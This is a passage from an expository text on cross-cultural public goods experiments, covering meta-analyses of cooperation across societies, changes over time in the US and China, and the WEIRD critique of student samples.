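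Earlier meta-analyses were much smaller and had other aims. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, studied how the rules of the game affect contributions. Of 349 potentially relevant studies, 27 met her criteria, and these included 711 groups of players. Players contributed an average of 37.7 percent of their endowments. This is below the usual first-round range of 40 to 60 percent, as expected for an average that includes later rounds. Players contributed more when the return per token was higher and when they could communicate.

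### Seventy societies in one analysis

Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues (2022) made a far larger comparison possible by building an archive of experiments, which they describe in *The Cooperation Databank*. They found 2,636 studies published up to 2017 in English, Chinese or Japanese, with 356,283 participants in 78 societies. Trained coders recorded each study's average cooperation, its participants and the rules of its game.

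*Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022) compares 70 societies using 1,506 of these studies, which supplied 2,271 estimates of cooperation from public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas. All of the estimates concern impersonal cooperation, which is cooperation between strangers who know nothing of each other's reputation and don't expect to meet again outside the experiment. That excludes games among villagers who know each other, so the results apply to modern market societies and not to the Machiguenga or the Orma.

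To combine the games, the researchers used a common measure, the cooperation rate *p*. In a graded game, *p* is the average contribution as a share of the most a player could give. In a yes-or-no game, it is the share of choices that were cooperative. They then converted each rate to a logit, ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], which keeps predicted rates between 0 and 100 percent.

Published experiments also differ in group size, payment, the order of moves, and whether players can talk or punish. Spadaro and colleagues therefore adjusted for ten study characteristics before comparing societies. One way to compare payoffs across games is the K index, which measures how far individual and group interests agree:

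K = (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if nobody does) ÷ (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

In the sixteen-city game these payoffs are 32, 20, 44 and 8 tokens, so K is 12 ÷ 36, or one third. The online prisoner's dilemma in 42 nations has payoffs of 20, 10, 30 and 0 units, so its K is also one third. By this measure the two games have the same degree of conflict, although the first has four players and the second has two.

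Spadaro and colleagues preregistered 17 hypotheses about why some societies might cooperate more than others. The hypotheses concerned institutions such as the rule of law, belief in a God who punishes wrongdoing, trust, values such as collectivism, and ecological conditions such as how easily people can form new relationships. None of the proposed factors explained differences in cooperation.

Cooperation varied very little between societies after the adjustments, and sorting the societies into eight cultural groups explained none of the variation. Pairs of societies with more distant cultures or languages differed only slightly more in cooperation, and genetic distance had no significant effect. Spadaro and colleagues argue that cultural distance should have had a strong effect if societies differed systematically.

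They repeated the analysis with 514 American studies from 41 states. States did not differ detectably, and only one of eight comparisons between regions was significant. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

### Who is in the pool

About 85 percent of the pooled studies used students and about 80 percent used Western samples, according to Andre and colleagues. These shares reflect the field's history. *How did cooperation research change over time?* (Balliet, Spadaro and colleagues, 2020) reports that the research began in the United States and had spread only to Canada and the United Kingdom by 1965. Early experiments relied heavily on psychology students playing prisoner's dilemmas. Public goods games became more common after 2000, and recruitment through the online labour market Mechanical Turk has since reduced the share of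 students.

If 80 percent of 1,506 studies are Western, about 300 remain for the rest of the world. Even an equal division among 40 non-Western societies would give each only seven or eight. The actual division is probably much less equal, because the search included Chinese and Japanese publications and should have found many studies from those two countries. The pooled studies can therefore be used to estimate average cooperation precisely in the United States, but not in most of the countries that would make the comparison interesting.

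### Sixty years of American experiments

The United States also has enough studies for researchers to track cooperation there over time. To test the common belief that Americans have become less willing to cooperate with strangers, Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, pooled 511 studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants. They found a small rise in cooperation, from 38 percent in 1956 to 46 percent in 2017 according to Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*. In one exploratory analysis, the rise took place between 1968 and 1999 and then stopped.

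Cooperation was higher after years in which national wealth, urbanisation, income inequality and the number of people living alone were higher. These links are weak evidence about causes, since almost any two things that rose over the same 60 years will be correlated. The experiments also changed over that time, and although Yuan and colleagues adjusted for group size, payoffs, communication and several other features, they could not adjust for every change.

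Cooperation rose more in China than in the United States, and faster. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 254 studies conducted between 1999 and 2019. The news site Silicon Canals reports increases of 36 percent in China and 21 percent in the United States. The American figure matches a rise from 38 to 46 percent, so both are presumably relative to the starting level.

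A country's level of cooperation can therefore change over time. The American rise of 8 percentage points is more than half the gap between the lowest and highest of the 42 nations in the online prisoner's dilemma. An average over studies from several decades combines different levels, and two countries could appear to differ, or appear alike, only because their studies date from different periods.

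### How small a difference could the pool detect?

Results also vary widely within the American data. After Yuan and colleagues adjusted for the year, the payoffs, communication, punishment and other features, the estimates still differed, with a standard deviation of about 0.62 on the logit scale. If the average cooperation rate is 42 percent, about two thirds of the estimates would fall between 28 and 57 percent. This variation is in addition to sampling error, so it must come from differences in instructions, recruitment and other details that the adjustments missed.

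If we assume that studies in other countries also vary by about 15 percentage points, we can calculate how far apart two countries' averages must be for the difference to be statistically significant.

| Estimates from each country | Gap needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 20 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 |

Romano and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma in 42 nations and found a 15-point difference between the lowest nation and the highest. With ten estimates per country, a meta-analysis could distinguish only countries near opposite ends of that range. Even this calculation overstates the precision of a meta-analysis, because it treats all estimates as independent and ignores the sampling error in each study.

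A pooled analysis tests all the countries together, so it can detect patterns too small to see in any single pair. But the noise still affects what share of the variation lies between countries. A range of 15 points among 42 nations implies a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 points. Differences of that size would account for only about 5 percent of the variation between estimates, which a researcher could fairly call very little. If the standard deviation were 12 points, as in the 125-country survey, differences between countries would account for almost 40 percent, which Spadaro and colleagues would hardly have missed.

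The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that cooperation among students in standard games does not vary between countries as much as the survey rates do. It is much weaker evidence against differences of the size Romano and colleagues found.

Other research suggests that these smaller differences are real. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* reports that societies with more cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma also had stricter norms against failing to cooperate over a shared resource. Random differences between samples would not produce that match.

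Pooling can also detect cultural differences in other games. *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology* (Marini and Ulivieri, 2024) combined published experiments on risk, tax evasion and the dictator game, and found that a country's individualism predicted how people behaved.

*A new meta-meta analysis says things I agree with* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study of changes within countries rather than differences between them. The study combined 1,126 laboratory experiments from 51 countries with measures of institutions between 1996 and 2017. People behaved more prosocially when their country's government was more effective and regulated less. This approach controls for permanent differences between countries, but laboratory methods also changed over those two decades, and some of the links may be coincidences of timing.

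### Why the survey and the meta-analysis disagree

In the 125-country survey, cooperation rates differed significantly in 63 percent of country pairs. Countries with higher rates also had more blood donors and higher COVID-19 vaccination rates, though Andre and colleagues did not adjust these comparisons for wealth, which could explain part of both links.

The disagreement may arise because students are alike everywhere. If so, survey respondents who resemble students should match the meta-analysis better than the general population does. Andre and colleagues tested this with respondents aged 35 or younger who had at least finished secondary school. Across 65 countries, the standardised link with the meta-analysis was −0.08 for all respondents and 0.00 for this group. The same restriction had strengthened the link with the sixteen-city experiment, whose participants were students.

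Pooled comparisons of students with other people don't support this explanation either. *Institutions and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 2,340 estimates from the same databank, found no significant difference between economics students and non-students. Yuan and colleagues found none between American students and non-students, but only 34 of their 660 estimates came from non-students. In both analyses, the students and non-students also took part in different experiments, so these comparisons are less reliable than the one in Oxford, where students gave less than other adults in the same game. Even if students and other adults cooperate equally on average, students could still vary less from country to country, but nobody has yet reported whether they do.

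The evidence that differing protocols add noise is stronger. The rules and sample characteristics in *Institutions and Cooperation* explained only 12.5 percent of the variation between estimates. Coders also disagreed too often about the number of rounds and what players learned between rounds, so the databank leaves out both. Both features affect average contributions. In Minsk, most of the fall in contributions came after round five, and in Lausanne, contributions fell faster among players who saw their earnings.

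Noise and the small number of estimates can together explain why the country rankings don't match. If countries differed as much as in the prisoner's dilemma and each had ten estimates, about two thirds of the variation in their averages would be noise. That much noise would shrink the standardised link of 0.26 between the survey and the prisoner's dilemma to about 0.15 in a comparison between the survey and the meta-analysis. With 65 countries, Andre and colleagues could not distinguish 0.15 from zero. They also note that the meta-analysis is uncorrelated with the prisoner's dilemma results. The unusual climate question can't explain that, because Romano and colleagues used a standard game.

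But noise can't explain why the survey rates vary so much more than the results of standard games. The difference between the games is a better explanation. In the survey, the benefit of cooperation goes to the climate charity, so national differences in concern about the climate, trust in a charity or need for cash could affect the rates without affecting a game in which the players themselves gain from cooperation. If we count only the respondents' own money, K in the survey is (70 − 100) ÷ (100 − 70), or −1, and Yuan and colleagues excluded games with a K below zero.

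The yes-or-no format can also enlarge differences. Suppose the amounts people would give up follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 dollars, centred on 30 dollars in one country and 35 in another. When researchers ask for 30 dollars, 50 percent agree in the first country and 69 percent in the second, so a 5-dollar difference in average willingness produces a 19-percentage-point difference in the cooperation rate.

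The 42-nation prisoner's dilemma experiment supports this explanation. Participants were adults of many ages and followed the same protocol in every country, so neither student samples nor differing rules could have hidden national differences. Yet national averages differed by no more than 15 points. The support is not conclusive, because the experiment used online panels, which in poorer countries miss many people whom Gallup's interviewers reached.

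The adjustments may also have removed real differences. If experimenters in one country usually let players talk, adjusting for communication could hide part of what distinguishes that country. But the features in *Institutions and Cooperation* together explained only 12.5 percent of the variation. Adjusting for them could remove at most about a third of a country effect that accounted for 40 percent of the variation, though it could remove all of one that accounted for 5 percent.

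Both *Institutions and Cooperation* and the American analysis mainly estimate one average effect of punishments and rewards for all their studies. In the sixteen cities, however, the option to punish doubled average contributions in Boston and slightly lowered them in Athens. A single average can't represent such a difference. The earlier meta-analysis of punishment experiments in 18 countries did find that the effect varied with trust. It could detect this partly because it compared games with and without punishment, often from the same study, which cancels much of the noise from differing protocols.

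The evidence suggests both that differing protocols and scarce data hide modest national differences in the meta-analysis, and that the climate choice produces larger differences than a standard public goods game would. Similarity among the students may also be part of the explanation, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### What could settle the question

Falk, Boneva and colleagues (2026) have published the data and code for *Homo cooperans*, which would allow a better test of the student explanation. Researchers could calculate how much cooperation rates vary between countries among young, educated respondents alone, after subtracting the variation due to small samples. If the standard deviation fell from 12 points to 3 or 4, the similarity of students across countries would become a leading explanation. If it hardly changed, the game would remain the likelier cause.

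Researchers could run a second test on the databank by adding artificial differences between countries, as large as those in the prisoner's dilemma, to the real estimates and seeing how often the analysis detects them. They could also limit the comparison to studies that used the same design in more than one country. This would leave far fewer studies, but the differences would be much easier to interpret.

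Neither test can show how Egyptians or Swedes outside universities would play a standard public goods game. To find out, researchers would have to give representative samples in both countries the climate choice and a public goods game, in random order and with stakes matched to local incomes. The public goods game might need to be a yes-or-no choice repeated with several amounts, because graded games confused some people in the survey's pre-tests. If the gap between the countries were large for the climate donation and small for the public good, most of the disagreement would come from which game was used.

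## The WEIRD critique and what it implies for game results

About four fifths of the pooled cooperation studies used Western samples, and most of their players were students. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, argue that such samples are a poor basis for claims about human behaviour in general. Their article, which made the term WEIRD widely known, covers far more than economic games. The journal printed it with 28 commentaries and a reply, which together contain most of the objections that matter for public goods experiments.

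### From narrow samples to claims about people

The WEIRD critique begins with who takes part in research. According to Henrich and colleagues, the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's review of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007 found that 68 percent of participants came from the United States and 96 percent from North America, Europe, Australia or Israel. These Western countries held only 12 percent of the world's population, so a person living in one of them was roughly 180 times as likely to be studied as a person living elsewhere. In the leading social psychology journal, 67 percent of the American samples and 80 percent of the others consisted entirely of students taking psychology courses.

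Arnett's count covered psychology journals, whereas most public goods experiments are in economics. Henrich and colleagues had no comparable count for economics, but they judged its samples to be not much more diverse than psychology's. They also credited economists with starting to recruit more widely.

Narrow samples do more harm when researchers draw broad conclusions from them. Articles in journals such as *Nature* and *Science* often report findings about "humans" or "people" based only on Western undergraduates, typically without even a cautionary footnote. Henrich and colleagues say that generalising this way would be reasonable if researchers had good evidence that populations hardly differ on the behaviour in question, or if the people they studied were near the middle of the human range, so that the generalisation would be at least roughly right.

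To see whether either condition holds, they compared industrialised with small-scale societies, Western with other industrialised societies, Americans with other Westerners, and American students with other Americans. They looked at findings that researchers had treated as universal, and left out traits that everyone expects to vary, such as personal values. One of these findings was a visual illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Its strength differed widely across 16 societies, and the American sample was the most susceptible. After many such comparisons, they concluded that both conditions often fail, and that Western undergraduates may be among the worst people to generalise from.

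Narrow samples can skew theories of human nature. In 2000 Martin Nowak and colleagues published an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game that matched the fair offers and frequent rejections of student players only after they added reputation. They concluded that humans evolved a sense of fairness in a world where others would hear how they behaved. But in some of the smallest societies people make low offers and rarely reject them, much as in the model without reputation. If all the data had come from Tsimane villages, the theorists would have had no reason to add reputation and would have drawn a different conclusion about human nature from the same mathematics.

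Henrich and colleagues give fairly modest advice. They want authors to state and defend how far their results extend, and reviewers to ask "Which people?" whenever an article makes a claim about people. They also want journals to require better descriptions of participants, and funders to give credit for hard-to-reach samples. They do not ask every experimenter to work in several countries.

### A weak claim and a strong one

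The critique combines two claims that need different evidence. The weak claim is that researchers should not assume a finding is universal before testing it in varied populations. A single society that behaves differently is enough to justify this caution. The strong claim is that WEIRD people are unusual, often at the far end of the human range. This claim needs evidence from many populations and many kinds of behaviour, because some population has to be at the far end of any one measure.

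Game results support the weak claim well. Besides the low ultimatum offers, Henrich and colleagues point out that people in about half of the small-scale societies sometimes reject offers of more than half the money, which students almost never do. They also cite a public goods study in which Herrmann and colleagues found antisocial punishment in many of their sixteen cities. Earlier experiments with Western students had shown little sign of it, and many researchers had assumed that the success of punishment in Zurich was true of humans in general.

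They base the strong claim mainly on bargaining games from the second phase of the field project. American adults made the highest average offers of 15 societies in the dictator game, nearly double those of the Hadza and the Tsimane. Their offers in the ultimatum game were the second-highest, and they tied for first in willingness to punish low offers. The researchers measured this willingness by calculating which offer would earn a proposer the most money, given how often people in that society rejected each amount.

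How unusual Americans appear depends partly on which villages represent the other societies. Gurven and colleagues ran the dictator game in nine other Tsimane villages and found an average offer of 41 percent, not far below the 47 percent that American adults in Missouri gave.

The second phase had no public goods game, and the public goods results from the first phase don't put Americans at an extreme. American students gave 43 percent, more than the Machiguenga and the Mapuche students but less than the other four groups. In the sixteen cities, Western and other students contributed almost the same amount when nobody could punish. Western cities had little antisocial punishment, and Boston had the least or close to it, but Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that students in Chengdu played much like those in Zurich. They also list the punishment of free riders among the similarities between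 Western and other societies. So the public goods results give the strong claim some support on the punishment of contributors, but very little on contributions.

They also compared students with other Americans. In Missouri, first-year students gave 32 percent in the dictator game, 15 percentage points less than the adults. Students also tend to contribute less to public goods than other adults do. Henrich and colleagues describe typical participants as possible outliers within an outlier population, but in these games students give less than most Americans, who give more than most people. A student average can therefore be closer to results from small-scale societies than an average of American adults would be.

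Their boldest suggestion is that Americans' habit of punishing free riders and sparing cooperators might contribute to the country's high worker productivity. A sample of students from one university in Boston provides little evidence about that.

### Odd people or odd experiments?

Henrich and colleagues counted 23 of the 28 commentaries as largely supportive and one as decisively opposed, though they noted that their firmest opponents may have chosen not to write. Several of the supporters still doubted the strong claim or the evidence for it.

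In *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) accept the call for broader samples but suspect, like Hagen and Hammerstein, that players in different societies interpret the same game differently. Outside an experiment, people hardly ever receive free money and have to share it with someone they know nothing about, so players have to decide whether the money is a gift or a wage and whether the other person has any right to it. The whale hunters of Lamalera may regard it as joint property, like a catch, while the Machiguenga and the Tsimane, who mostly grow food for their own families, may regard it as theirs to keep. People with the same sense of fairness could then divide the money very differently.

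The proposed test is to give players in both societies the same details about where the money came from and how the players are related, and then see whether they respond in the same way. In a public goods game, for example, the experimenter could tell everyone that the endowment was pay for a morning's work the whole group had done. If the gap in contributions between the two societies shrank, part of it must have come from what players had assumed when they weren't given these details.

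The Orma, who named the game after their own village collections, fit this argument well, but the sixteen-city results fit it less easily. If students in Boston and Athens had disagreed only about who owned the tokens, the disagreement should have affected the game both with and without punishment. But Western and other cities differed mainly when players could punish. To explain this by interpretation, one would have to show why students in different cities understood the punishment itself differently, perhaps as a correction in one place and an insult in another. Such a difference is plausible, but it is separate from a disagreement about ownership.

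In their reply, Henrich and colleagues said that the second phase of the field project had already dealt with these concerns. The fieldworkers used standard instructions, tested players' understanding, interviewed them afterwards about what they thought the game meant, and added versions with more context and stricter anonymity. The main results held up. This is a strong answer for the ultimatum and dictator games, but a weaker one for public goods games, which nobody played in that phase.

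Another commentary cited the Tsimane research in which game offers did not predict who dug the well or shared food, and asked whether the games measure anything real. Henrich and colleagues replied that nobody should have expected the games to predict such behaviour. They argued that games with anonymous partners reveal people's norms for dealing with strangers, and so should predict behaviour towards strangers. As evidence, they cited studies in which people who were more trustworthy in a trust game repaid small loans more often, and people who gave more in a dictator game donated more to hurricane victims.

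If they are right, the games remain useful, but for a narrower purpose. A low contribution from a Machiguenga player would be some evidence of how he behaves in an unfamiliar arrangement with no known partner, but little evidence of whether he helps his neighbours. The one public goods result they cited in support was that antisocial punishment is rarer in richer countries and in those with stronger rule of law and civic norms. That correlation compares countries and concerns punishment, so it doesn't show that contributions predict how individuals treat strangers.

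### Choosing what to compare

Western researchers also invented most of the experiments and naturally kept the designs that gave clear results with their own students. Two commentators compared this to a study of humour. If researchers keep only the jokes that make American students laugh and then tell them around the world, Americans will seem to have the strongest sense of humour. Psychologists who had started with Chinese rice farmers might have concluded that the farmers were the outliers. The commentators added that if researchers had chosen the first population to study at random from a thousand, they would have had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing the most extreme one.

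Henrich and colleagues answered that this was not a coincidence. Only a rich society with a scientific tradition and a strong interest in individual minds was likely to produce such a body of research, and those same features could make its people unusual. They conceded, however, that nobody knows whether WEIRD people would still stand out if researchers elsewhere had chosen the topics. The strong claim therefore covers only behaviours that Western researchers have so far thought worth measuring.

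The punishment game may be an example of this bias. It became a standard design after it raised contributions in Zurich and similar laboratories, and when researchers ran it elsewhere, Western students ranked near the top. A rule developed because it raised contributions in Muscat or Athens might well produce a different ranking. The antisocial punishment in those cities is still real, but this objection weakens the inference that Western students are better at sustaining cooperation in general.

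Only one commentary rejected the main argument, on the grounds that different behaviour can come from the same underlying process. For instance, people eat very different foods, but everyone needs to eat. Henrich and colleagues replied that such a claim can never be disproved if its defenders may attribute every observed difference to a hidden similarity.

Public goods research can resolve this dispute because contribution tables separately measure one underlying process, how people respond to others' contributions. Weber and colleagues, for example, found that students in Morocco and Turkey contributed less than those in the United States and the United Kingdom, but were similarly willing to match others. Average contributions did not generalise across those countries, while students' responses to others largely did, and neither result was guaranteed.

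### When students are the right players

The economist Simon Gächter, who helped run the sixteen-city experiment, defended student samples for some purposes. In *(Dis)advantages of student subjects* (2010), he points out that because economic theories usually aren't restricted to particular kinds of people, any sample can provide a first test of them. For example, a theory that people care only about their own earnings applies to Zurich students too.

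Gächter also argues that students are often the best choice. Many theories assume players who reason well, and students are educated and used to learning new tasks, so a surprising result is less likely to come from a failure to understand the game. They are also cheap and easy to recruit, which lets other researchers repeat an experiment. In comparisons between countries, using students keeps age and education similar, so differences in these are less likely to be mistaken for cultural ones. Gächter regards results from students as a benchmark that researchers should then extend to other groups.

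Later work has weakened the part of this case about understanding. In Lausanne, where most participants were students, many misunderstood how to earn the most. Students' talent for learning could also distort the results. If contributions decline partly because players learn how to earn more, quick learners' contributions should fall faster than the general population's.

His argument works best for refuting theories. A failure among students anywhere counts against a theory that claims to cover everyone, but a success among students in Zurich doesn't show that the theory holds elsewhere. Theories of fairness and conditional cooperation that researchers developed to explain student behaviour have therefore had an easier test than their general wording suggests.

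### From a label to a distance

The acronym WEIRD covers five traits, and a comparison between a WEIRD and a non-WEIRD sample rarely shows which of them matters. Students in Chengdu are not Western, but they are educated and live in an industrial city. The Machiguenga differ from American students on nearly every trait.

In 2020 the behavioural scientist Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, including Henrich, proposed replacing the label with a number. They borrowed a statistic that geneticists use to measure how far two populations have diverged, and applied it to answers from the World Values Survey. For a single question, a simplified version is

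distance = 1 − (disagreement within each country, averaged ÷ disagreement in the two countries combined)

where disagreement is the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. Suppose 80 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another say yes to a question. Two people disagree with a probability of 0.32 in the first country and 0.48 in the second, an average of 0.40. If we combine equal numbers from both, 60 percent say yes and the probability is 0.48. The distance is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.17. It would be 0 if both countries answered alike, and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no. The full measure combines many questions.

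Researchers can measure cultural distance from any country. Muthukrishna and colleagues published distances from both the United States and China, and found that regions within the United States differed relatively little from one another. Researchers planning a public goods experiment can use these distances to choose countries increasingly far from those already studied, instead of adding one "non-Western" sample and treating it as a test of universality.

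A distance doesn't show the direction of a difference, though. It can show that Minsk and Istanbul both differ from Boston, but not that Minsk contributed more than Boston in the ordinary game and Istanbul less. It also covers only places with survey data, which excludes most small-scale societies. Greater distance went with clearly larger gaps in cooperation in the 125-country climate survey, but with only slightly larger ones in the meta-analysis of 70 societies.

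The measure partly answers an objection from 2010, when two anthropologists complained that Henrich and colleagues treated "small-scale societies" as one category, although such societies can differ as much from one another as from the West. Henrich and colleagues replied that their article had shown results for each society separately and used the broad groups only to organise scattered data. Researchers still commonly divided the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, and in 2021 the psychologist Sakshi Ghai urged them to abandon the division because it puts most of humanity into a leftover category and hides the diversity on both sides. The sixteen-city results support her argument, since average contributions varied widely within both groups of cities.

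### Who takes part now

Sampling in psychology changed slowly in the decade after Arnett's first count. He repeated it with Amber Thalmayer and Cecilia Toscanelli for articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that the American share of samples was still a little over 60 percent. Most of the samples that replaced American ones came from other English-speaking countries and Western Europe, so the Western share fell little. Mostafa Salari Rad and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the samples in the 2014 volume of *Psychological Science*, another leading journal, were Western.

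Both audits cover psychology and stop before 2019, so they leave out the large multi-country experiments of recent years. These experiments change the balance much more if one counts participants rather than studies. The climate survey in 125 countries was a single study, but it had 101,123 participants, more than a quarter as many as all 2,636 studies in the Cooperation Databank combined. Counting participants is more informative about how well researchers know the world's populations, and counting studies about what a typical researcher does.

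Online recruitment has widened samples less than one might expect. Of 564,502 people who filled in an online personality questionnaire in 2009, 20 percent lived outside the West, though the questionnaire was available only in English, Spanish, German and Dutch.

Some researchers have tried simulating the missing non-WEIRD participants. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) gave the language model GPT-3.5 cultural profiles of six small-scale societies, including the Machiguenga and the Orma, and had it play dictator and ultimatum games. They did not include a public goods game. Where published results existed, they checked only whether the model's answers broadly resembled them. The simulated players rejected ultimatum offers more often than real people had.

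### What a sample of Western students can establish

How much a narrow sample matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from it. Almost any sample can show that a behaviour exists, and Henrich and colleagues accept WEIRD samples for this purpose. When Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let Zurich students punish free riders they would never meet again, many paid to do so. Provided the students understood the game, that was enough to refute the idea that people punish only when they can gain from it later. But the same sample could not have shown that a behaviour doesn't exist. A researcher who concluded from such experiments that people don't punish generous contributors would have been wrong about much of the world.

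Claims about how common a behaviour is depend heavily on who is in the sample. Fischbacher and Gächter classified 55 percent of 140 Zurich students as conditional cooperators. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about 8 percentage points, but it covers only chance variation in which students from that pool took part, not differences between Zurich students and Swiss pensioners or Honduran farmers. Testing 14,000 students instead of 140 would reduce the margin to less than 1 point without making the sample any more representative of those other groups.

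An experiment can also show the direction of a treatment's effect, such as whether an option to punish raises contributions. Average contributions were clearly higher with punishment in all seven Western cities, but in four of the other nine cities they barely changed or fell slightly. Researchers often hope that treatment effects generalise better than averages do, since a population can start from a lower level and still respond in the same direction, but these results are a reason not to rely on that. An economist with only the Western results would have had seven successful replications and every reason to feel confident. Those replications make the result more certain for similar places, but only tests in different places can show how far it extends.

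Claims about why people behave as they do are the hardest to extend to other societies. Because Burton-Chellew and Guérin randomly varied what players saw between rounds, their experiment is good evidence that information about earnings sped up the decline in contributions among the Lausanne participants. It also counts against any general theory in which players react only to one another's contributions. It doesn't show that Honduran villagers gave less over time for the same reason, or that their decline was milder because they learned more slowly. To explain that difference, researchers would have to vary the same information in both places, because a cause that operates in both could still be much stronger in one.
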